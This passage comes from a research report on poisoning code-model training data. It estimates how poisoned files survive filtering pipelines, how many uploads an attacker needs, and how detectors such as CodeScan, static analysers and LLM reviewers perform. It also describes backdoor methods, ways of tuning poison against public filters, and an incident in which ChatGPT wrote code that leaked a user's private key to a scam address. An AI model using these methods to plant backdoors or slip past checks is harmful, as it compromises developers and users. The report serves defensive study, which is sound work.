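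| Model | Disguised from analysers: not named | Disguised from analysers: named | Also disguised from GPT-4: not named | Also disguised from GPT-4: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 67% | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model, found nearly all the code that the analysers had missed. However, every snippet was insecure, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100% when the prompt named the weakness. The test therefore can't measure the false positive rate, which a corpus builder needs to know before removing files based on a model's output.

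Attackers can also use newer models. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce an insecure snippet that GPT-5 itself failed to detect. As with static analysis, an attacker who knows which model will review the corpus can keep rewriting a file until it passes.

### What does it cost to read a trillion tokens?

The cost tables in the same paper imply that GPT-5 mini cost about $0.27 to $1.48 per million tokens in 2026, depending on the task. The range probably reflects how much the model wrote, because providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. At these prices, one pass over the 4.9 trillion tokens in the training subset of The Stack v3 would cost roughly $1.3 million to $7 million.

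Most academic groups cannot afford that, though a large AI company can. The lower figure is also for a model that reads each file once and answers in a few words. Having it explain its verdicts or read other files from the same repository for context would cost more.

Using simple rules to choose which files the model reads would be cheaper. If 5% of the tokens are in files that handle passwords, encryption, web requests or database queries, reading only those files would cost between $13,500 and $74,000 per trillion tokens in the corpus. A stronger model or a person could then review the files that the cheap model flags. This approach would miss poison in files that the rules leave out.

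### Detectors that look for statistical traces

Statistical detectors look for traces that poison leaves in a dataset, such as words or lines that don't fit the surrounding code. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a simple language model on a few clean samples, search for words whose removal makes the code more predictable, and discard every sample that contains those words. On datasets for tasks such as finding defects, the method caught all the poisoned samples and wrongly removed an average of 8.30% of the clean ones. Such methods suit small labelled datasets because the samples resemble one another and experimenters usually poison several percent of them, so a repeated trigger stands out. A pretraining corpus mixes hundreds of languages and styles, poison may be less than a millionth of it, and the same error rate would remove 83 million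 clean files from a billion. Some detectors are also slow. In *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for unusual lines and process about 88 samples a minute on two graphics cards. At that rate, a billion files would take about 22 years.

Most of these methods detect triggers, but some attacks have none. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested two well-known detectors on an attack that replaces the secure solution to a programming task with an insecure one and leaves the task description unchanged. She fine-tuned three small models on 1,200 examples, up to 20% of which were poisoned. Both detectors examine the numbers that the trained model computes internally for each example. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which these numbers vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along them. Activation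 clustering sorts the examples into two groups and treats one as suspect.

Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked well. Improta scored them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned. With 20% poison, the best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, while flagging every example would have scored 0.33. When the data contained no poison, one version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples. The static analyser Semgrep did better on the same poisoned data, with an F1 of 0.70.

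The models in this test were small and old, and a newer model's internal numbers might separate secure from insecure code more clearly. But both detectors need a model that has already trained on the poisoned code. To use them on pretraining data, a developer would have to pay for a full training run, clean the corpus and then train again.

### Testing the finished model with CodeScan

Auditors can also start with the trained model, where a few hundred poisoned files may have produced one visible behaviour. They don't know the trigger, but CodeScan, a tool by Yan and colleagues, doesn't need it, because a poisoned model that has written the first token of its payload will often write the rest without the trigger.

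To check for a planted preference for ECB, for example, auditors would collect 20 ordinary, unfinished encryption scripts that a clean model would complete safely. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of all 20, lets the model continue each one, and repeats this with the next token in a long list. For most tokens, the 20 continuations differ, but if the token begins the payload, many of them will contain the same code.

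An earlier tool, BAIT, looked for continuations that matched word for word. This works poorly on code because a model may write the payload with different variable names each time. Harmless code can also be repetitive, as when the word "month" leads to the same list of twelve months. CodeScan instead replaces names and values with placeholders and compares the structure of each line. It generally keeps a structure that appears in more than five of the 20 continuations and at least twice as often as the next most common one. GPT-5 mini then judges whether the repeated code contains the weakness the auditors named.

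The team fine-tuned 111 models of about 7 billion parameters, 84 of them on data poisoned using Covert, TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker and the attack of Schuster and colleagues. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, and for 81 of them it recovered code with the planted weakness. It also wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models, or 7.41%. Scanning a poisoned model took just under an hour on average. The team also tested six larger models, with up to 34 billion parameters, and reports that CodeScan worked on those too.

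CodeScan depends on auditors guessing the right weakness to scan for. The experiments covered three weaknesses in detail and two others briefly. If auditors scanned a clean model for 240 weaknesses, at the experiment's limit of six hours each, the work could take about two months on one machine. At a false positive rate of 7.41% per scan, they should also expect about 18 false alarms. These would be easy to check by hand, but CodeScan would still miss a payload that is not a security weakness, such as a preference for one company's library.

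The poisoned models had also learned their payloads in fine-tuning, mostly from data with a poison rate of 1% to 5%. In a separate test on one model, the team lowered the rate to as little as 0.2%, and CodeScan detected the attack at every tested rate where it often succeeded. An attacker could instead teach the model several forms of the same weakness. When the team mixed three forms, CodeScan found two but missed the third, which rarely appeared in the model's suggestions. Nobody has reported testing CodeScan on a model poisoned with a few hundred files in pretraining.

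### Scam addresses in generated code

Code that passes an analyser can also be harmful because of the web address it contacts. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a trading site that had no official API. ChatGPT wrote one that sent his wallet's private key to a scam address. He debugged the script with ChatGPT's help, ran it, and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. According to *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025), the scammers had published documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a platform for testing APIs.

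To measure how common such suggestions are, Chen and colleagues used two blocklists of scam sites to collect the text of 28,570 pages that were still online. Language models turned the text into ordinary programming requests, and four widely used models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs in response. Three security services then checked the addresses in the programs. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged as malicious.

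The rate in everyday use is presumably much lower, because every request in the audit came from a scam page. For an even harder follow-up test, the team selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce a malicious address and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The share of requests that produced a malicious address ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for a DeepSeek model. Gemini refused about 40% of the requests, and 22.3% of the programs it did complete contained a malicious address.

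The DeepSeek model's rate was 48.8% on the 1,035 requests that named no scam site, slightly higher than its overall rate. A model could have copied the address from the prompt only in the other requests, about a quarter of the total. The models had no web search in this test, so they must have either learned the remaining addresses in training or made them up.

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated training data on a large scale. That is the most likely explanation for many of the addresses, especially given the fake documentation on GitHub. But a model might also invent an address because it sounds like a real service, and a scammer might have registered it for the same reason. The main study does not trace the addresses to training files, so it cannot show how often this happened.

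A corpus builder can check every address in the corpus against a blocklist before training with little effort. The audit also found addresses that the original blocklists lacked, so a filter using those lists would have missed them. The maintainers of one list confirmed and added 62 of these addresses. A general safety model is a poor substitute for a blocklist because the text of the code seldom reveals who controls an address. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged only 8.43% of the malicious programs.

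### From a bad output to a file

To trace an output to its source, auditors need the model's exact training text, a searchable index of that text, and each file's original identifier. A scam address is the easiest output to trace. Auditors search for it, list the files that contain it, and look up who published them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, offers a tool called OLMoTrace that finds passages in the data that match a model's output word for word.

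A poisoned suggestion is much harder to trace when it matches a common coding habit. If a model suggests ECB, a search will return every file that uses ECB, with the planted scripts mixed in among legitimate ones. If the attacker used TrojanPuzzle, a search for the complete line won't find the planted files, because none of them contains the whole payload.

Auditors could search for suspicious names without waiting for a bad output. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building a list of genuine names from half of their sample of The Stack and checking the other half against it. The method wrongly marked 61.5% of the genuine names as fake. Programmers create new names all the time, so a name's absence from a list is very weak evidence that it is fake.

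Even an exact match does not prove that a file caused the behaviour, because the model may have learned it from another file or from many files together. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect files and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is too expensive to do often with a large model. Retraining a smaller model costs less, but the result might not carry over, because earlier experiments found that poisoning can affect small and large models differently.

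If the test points to certain files, the auditors can look for identical copies and for other files by the same author or with the same structure. If the developer has kept the corpus and its records, one bad output can therefore lead the auditors to many poisoned files that a random sample would almost certainly have missed.

### What can outsiders check when the corpus is closed?

Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on the model's behaviour and on public collections that the company may have used. Tools such as CodeScan and Scam2Prompt need only to send prompts and read the answers. They can show that a model has a problem, but only the company can search its corpus for the cause.

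Common Crawl publishes its index and archived pages, so anyone can check whether it captured a particular page. Zhang and colleagues did this to find deliberately generated junk. Checking the index alone is not enough, because it can list an address even if the archive stored only an error message or a harmless page. For code, a developer can look up a repository in The Stack. A match shows that its code was available to anyone who used that collection, but a company may have filtered it out. A missing match is also inconclusive, because companies run their own crawlers.

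The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for this summary, in which companies name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish its summary.

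Outsiders can learn from a summary that a model trained on The Stack v2, and can then examine that dataset. But an entry for github.com doesn't show whether a company took ten repositories from the domain or 200 million. The template does not require a list of files or their hashes, so nobody can use the summary to check whether a particular poisoned file was in the corpus.

Companies could allow that check without publishing their data. A security researcher who found a poisoned file could send its hash, and the company could say whether the corpus contained an identical copy, if it had kept the hashes of the original files. Researchers would have to trust the answer unless an independent auditor had access to the records.

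## How far do these measures together lower the risk at pretraining scale?

A poisoned file has to get past every filter in a pipeline, so several weak filters might together make a strong one. That depends on how much poison each filter removes and whether later filters catch what earlier ones missed. Researchers have measured how much deliberately faulty code survives one nearly complete pipeline. The effect of adding more filters can mostly be worked out by arithmetic.

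### What a whole pipeline lets through

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the main steps of the StarCoder2 pipeline and ran 1,003 code files from Poison Fountain through it. For comparison, they also ran 2,000 files from The Stack, which had already been curated once, and 2,000 unfiltered files from 104 GitHub repositories in eight programming languages. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain files, 95.3% of the files from The Stack and 95.0% of the unfiltered files.

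As a poison filter, the pipeline had a recall of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be chance. The pipeline also didn't pick out the faulty files within Poison Fountain's output. Among the hand-checked code files, 65.2% of those that survived filtering were faulty, barely less than the 66.5% before filtering.

The pipeline's rules check the form of a file, and the Poison Fountain code is normal in form, with 99.7% of it syntactically valid. A filter that checked whether imported libraries exist would remove proportionally more clean code than poison. Only 3.0% of the Poison Fountain files import something that the researchers' tool could not find, compared with 10.0% of the files from The Stack.

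Poisoned files from the TrojanPuzzle attack, which is known to change a model's behaviour, survived about as often as their clean originals. Zhang and colleagues compared 180 poisoned files with the originals in three sets of 60. The poisoned files' survival rate was 0 to 3.3 percentage points lower, a difference of at most two files per set.

The true survival rate could be lower for three reasons. The rebuilt pipeline had no licence selection or malware scan, though neither would stop much of this code. Near-duplicate removal presumably compared each file only with others in the test, whereas in a real corpus it might remove a tampered copy and keep the original. The rebuilt pipeline also left out the mixing step. BigCode discarded so much Java in that step that it probably removed far more poisoned Java files than the format rules did.

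The test also assumes that the code reaches a public repository and that a crawler collects it. The unfiltered sample came from repositories with 5 to 500 stars, so it leaves out unstarred repositories, where a new attacker would start. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the surviving files, so the 93.6% measures exposure to faulty code rather than harm.

Pipelines for web text remove much more, though not by detecting errors. The table shows the survival rates of 968 Poison Fountain text documents, most written like technical documentation, and of 2,000 genuine technical documents of similar length. The last column gives the number of pages an attacker would need to have crawled for 250 to survive.

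| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text | Genuine documentation | Pages needed for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% | about 490 |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% | about 1,900 |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 250,000 |

The filtering behind DCLM-baseline, a heavily filtered web dataset, removes 99.9% of this material but also 99.8% of the genuine documentation. It is a strong defence only because it discards nearly everything of this kind. The figure of 250,000 is also very rough, because the 0.1% that the filtering misses is about one document out of 968.

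Whether web text survives filtering depends heavily on page layout. When Zhang and colleagues changed a single detail of the page format for one tarpit's text, its survival rate through the FineWeb pipeline fell from 91.9% to 16.4%. An attacker who can run a public pipeline locally can look for such details before publishing anything.

### The chance that a web comment reaches a corpus

Filtering is only the last stage that an attacker's text must pass to enter a corpus. HalfLife, Graf and colleagues' estimate for the whole route, multiplies three probabilities: that the attacker can put text on a page, that the text remains after the page is converted to plain text, and that the page then passes the filters.

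They applied it to comments on other people's websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The team replaced real comments in the archived pages with poisoned ones, and 71.9% of these were still present after text extraction. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed rules about length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a language filter, and 47.1% of the rest passed a quality classifier, which makes 5.5% for the three together. The estimate is therefore

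0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Each factor applies only to pages that got through the stage before, so the multiplication does not assume that the stages are independent.

Getting 250 poisoned pages through takes roughly 190,000 attempts, but most of these fail because the page has nowhere to comment. A posted comment has a 4% chance of getting through, so an attacker who skips such pages has to post only about 6,300 comments.

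Other parts of the estimate favor the attacker. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and a live site may delete spam. The sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already visited, so the calculation also assumes that the crawler returns after the attacker posts.

Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker by having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the comments' chance of passing them. This is probably because the filters evaluate the whole page, most of which the attacker did not write.

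They also tried the method on automatically placed advertisements. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, because these advertisements load only when a browser opens the page. The chance of poisoned text entering the archive this way is therefore practically zero, however good or bad the filters are.

### The same estimate for a repository

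For a file in a new GitHub repository, all three factors change:

| Stage | Web comment | File in a new repository |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can publish it | 3.4% of pages | Close to 100% |
| The corpus builder collects it | 71.9% | Not measured |
| It passes the filters | 5.5% | 93.6% for Poison Fountain code |

The chance that a builder collects the repository is unknown. It depends on how long the repository stays online, how much of GitHub the builder crawls, and any conditions such as a minimum star count. A repository that is online for only six weeks of the year has about a 12% chance of being collected, which gives a planted file about an 11% chance of getting into the corpus. That chance rises to about 94% if the repository stays online all year and the builder sets no conditions. In both cases, a planted file is more likely to get in than a posted comment, which has a 4% chance.

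The attacker also has more control over code, because someone who creates a repository writes everything the filters look at, whereas a commenter only adds a few sentences to someone else's page. Revising files until they pass the filters should therefore work better for code than it did for comments.

### How many files must an attacker upload?

Suppose the attacker needs *n* poisoned files in the final corpus. The existing pipeline keeps a share *p* of them, and the builder adds a new filter with recall *R*, which lets through the share 1 − *R*. If a crawler collects *N* uploaded files, about *N* × *p* × (1 − *R*) reach the corpus. Setting this equal to *n* gives

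*N* = *n* / (*p*(1 − *R*))

The table uses the measured *p* of 0.936. The 250 documents in its first row were enough to teach a model to output gibberish. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted barely worked with 2,500 documents, but it worked well with about 500,000 when its trigger was a file path.

| Poisoned files needed | No added filter | 90% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
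| 250 | 267 | 2,670 | 26,700 | 267,000 |
| 2,500 | 2,670 | 26,700 | 267,000 | 2.7 million |
| 500,000 | 534,000 | 5.3 million | 53 million | 534 million |

Improving a filter from 90% to 99% recall multiplies the number of poisoned files an attacker must upload by ten, as much as introducing the 90% filter did. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall. These figures are averages, and an attacker who wants to be 95% sure of getting 250 files past a filter with 99% recall would need to upload about 11% more than the average.

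The formula also gives the recall a builder needs against an attack of a given size. If an operation like FakeGit put one poisoned file in each of its 7,600 repositories, the added filter would need a recall of about 96.5% to keep the number in the corpus below 250. It would need 99.65% with ten files per repository, and about 99.95% with 66. Adding files to existing repositories is easy for an attacker, so the required recall can rise quickly.

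This calculation assumes that the attacker uploads files without knowing which ones the filter will catch. If the filter is public, the attacker can generate 2,670 files, run the filter on them, and upload only the 267 or so that pass. A filter with 90% recall then forces the attacker to write ten times as many files but not to publish any more, and a language model can do much of the writing. The calculation is more accurate for a filter that the builder keeps private, or for one that depends on information the attacker can't reproduce, such as a comparison with every other file in the crawl.

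### The cost in honest code

A filter with a 1% false positive rate discards ten million honest files from a corpus of a billion, along with perhaps a few hundred poisoned ones.

Losing one per cent is minor compared with the effect of requiring at least five GitHub stars, which removed more than 40% of files in the SantaCoder data. But false positives aren't spread evenly across the code. A filter for weak encryption makes nearly all its mistakes on code that deals with encryption, so a 1% loss overall could include a large part of the honest code on that subject, which also teaches a model the safe choice.

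The builder could have flagged files checked before deleting them. At one minute each, ten million files would take one person about 93 working years. StarCoder2's training files averaged roughly 1,500 tokens, so ten million files of that size would hold about 15 billion tokens, and a language model could check them for between about $4,000 and $22,000 at GPT-5 mini's 2026 prices. This second check can restore clean files that were wrongly flagged, but it can't catch poisoned files that the filter missed. If it wrongly clears 5% of the poisoned files that were flagged, a recall of 90% falls to 85.5%.

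### Do the layers fail independently?

If two filters each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, both miss a poisoned file only 1% of the time. Removing every file that either filter flags therefore raises recall to 99%, and the attacker needs 26,700 uploads instead of 2,670. False positives nearly double, to 19.9 million in a billion files.

The builder could instead remove only the files that both filters flag. This loses just 100,000 clean files, but recall drops to 81%, so an attacker can get 250 poisoned files into the training data with 1,400 uploads.

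If both filters tend to miss the same poisoned files, most of the gain from the second one disappears. Suppose the second filter catches only a fifth of the poisoned files that the first one missed. Then 8% get past both, and the attacker needs about 3,300 uploads. The second filter has raised the number of uploads needed by only a quarter, and it may have removed millions more legitimate files.

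The measurements suggest that filters of the same type miss the same code. StarCoder2's pipeline has many rules, but nearly all of them check format, and code with a normal format passes all of those. In the CodeBreaker study, the researchers selected code that three analysers missed, and nearly all of it also passed two others, so running five analysers on such code is hardly better than running three.

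Layers that check different properties should do better, at least against an attacker who hasn't prepared for them. A file's star count need not be related to whether its text is a near-duplicate or its code is insecure. But an attacker who knows about all three checks can buy stars, write files that don't resemble one another, and disguise the payload. Each layer then adds the effort or expense of evading it, rather than multiplying the number of uploads needed, and some layers can be evaded for a few dollars.

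The difference is easiest to see with 1,000 planted scripts, all of which get collected:

- If the scripts are nearly identical and openly select ECB, near-duplicate removal leaves one, and an analyser with a rule against ECB removes it. Publishing more copies gains nothing.
- If every script is different but ECB is still in plain view, near-duplicate removal has no effect and the format rules leave about 936. An analyser would remove nearly all of these, along with honest code that uses ECB. StarCoder2's pipeline had no such analyser.
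- If the scripts are different and the attacker has also tested them against the common analysers, about 936 still remain after static analysis. A language model might find most of them. GPT-5 mini recognised 95% of disguised snippets in one test, which would leave about 47, and the attacker would need some 5,300 uploads to land 250.

The last calculation is optimistic for the defender, because GPT-5 mini's false positive rate on such code is unknown and an attacker can test files against the same model before publishing them.

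### Trusted sources and lower weights

A builder could avoid having to recognise poison by deciding in advance which sources to trust. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, and treating text that appears between two crawls of a page as higher risk. Neither team tested these ideas.

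The strictest version is to train only on a list of approved projects. An attacker then gains nothing by uploading files to new repositories, however many files they upload, and has to get code into a listed project. The builder can also watch a short list closely. The drawback is that the list supplies much less code. If a builder approved 10,000 projects with 1,000 files each, they would have 10 million files, about 2% of what StarCoder2 used in its main languages.

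A milder version keeps all sources but samples the unknown ones less often. If the builder keeps one file in ten from unknown repositories, an attacker needs ten times as many uploads, the same as with a filter that has 90% recall. But sampling also discards 90% of the clean files from those repositories, so if they supply 40% of the corpus, the builder loses 36% of all its files. Unlike with an ordinary filter, an attacker can't improve a file's chances by rewriting it, and can avoid the sampling only by getting into the trusted group.

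Developers could also train on the most trusted code last. Many already follow the main part of pretraining with a stage that gives more weight to high-quality data, and they could limit the code in that stage to approved projects, so that clean code follows any poison in the broad corpus. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how well poison would last through such a stage. Their own backdoor survived all the clean post-training they gave it, which is a reason not to count on later clean data to remove a backdoor. A poisoned file in an approved project would also do more damage under this schedule, because the model would train on it late and with extra weight.

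### Rewriting the whole corpus

A developer can have a language model rewrite all the files instead of deciding which ones to remove. Graf and colleagues tested this on web pages containing four types of poison. They split each page into paragraphs, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia, and then checked what poison was left.

| Planted material | Pages | Still present |
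|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| The trigger for harmful answers | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting almost eliminated poison that depends on exact strings, but kept about two thirds of the claims. It also kept 70.0% of the harmful answers, although it mostly removed their trigger. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it also preserves poison that doesn't depend on exact wording.

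Rewriting adds another survival rate to the upload formula. If rewriting affected code as it did these web pages, an attacker would need about 410 uploads for 250 copies of a planted claim to survive, and about 4,000 for 250 copies of the trigger to survive. That trigger was a meaningless string, though, and a company's name or an ordinary file path would probably survive more often because a careful paraphrase keeps names.

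The experiment used prose, and code may behave differently. A model asked to tidy a backup script without changing what it does should leave ECB in place. A model also asked to correct mistakes might replace it, but it would first have to recognise the mistake, just as a model used as a filter must. If the developer keeps several rewritten versions of each file, rewriting can increase the amount of poison. With three versions and a survival rate of 65.3%, each planted claim becomes about two copies on average.

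Results from smaller datasets are mixed. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) rewrote data containing five types of backdoor before fine-tuning four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on it. On three of the four models, every rewriting method it tested did much better than CleanGen, a defence that runs while the trained model generates text. One method also gave the rewriting model harmless texts as examples.

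Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe an attack that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has no obvious connection with that trait. They report that a defender who knows exactly how the poison got into the dataset still can't filter it out, and that the method can plant behaviour that appears only after a password. They recommend auditing the trained model and examining its internals, in addition to filtering.

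This is the clearest sign that data filters can all fail for the same reason. If no single sample looks wrong, adding another filter that examines samples one at a time won't help. Ordinary insecure code may not escape as easily, because its flaw is visible in the text.

### The pressure to filter less

Developers filter mainly because they believe it improves models, and any protection against poison is a side effect. Filtering may not improve the largest models, however. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on raw Common Crawl text with models trained on filtered versions of it.

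They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, for many passes if that helped, and measured how well each model predicted ordinary text. Small models did better with filtered data, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample once they had trained long enough.

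Mohri and colleagues even added documents made of random letters and documents with shuffled words, and the models tolerated both. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters did better with moderate amounts of shuffled text than with none. The researchers suggest that large models can keep bad data separate from good data, while small ones lack the capacity to do so.

For now, this gives developers little reason to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on raw Common Crawl, at 240 trillion tokens, would start to give better results than training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ computing operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times less, and expect filtering to remain useful wherever computing power is the limit. But developers who accept the argument may loosen their filters as models grow, including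 those that happen to remove some poison.

The experiments do not show that large models are safe from poisoning, because random letters don't train a model toward a specific error as a poisoned file does. Mohri and colleagues expect that false statements would do harm if there were enough of them. In a brief check of Common Crawl documents on four school and university subjects, they found that documents supporting the correct answer were at least ten times as common as those contradicting it. An invented trigger, however, would appear only in the planted documents, so there would be no correct ones to outnumber them.

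Their measure would also miss a backdoor, because it averages over ordinary text. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored 58.5% on a set of general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. If a large model can keep unusual data separate from the rest, it may also be able to keep a backdoor separate, so that the backdoor doesn't harm its ordinary performance and goes unnoticed.

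The case against filtering is weakest for filters that remove little. The filters Mohri and colleagues tested discarded between about half and 98% of the text, while a security filter with a false positive rate of 1% discards 1% of the clean code. A developer could drop the broad quality rules and keep the narrow security checks, but would then have to judge those checks by how much poisoned code they catch, since they may not improve the model's test scores.
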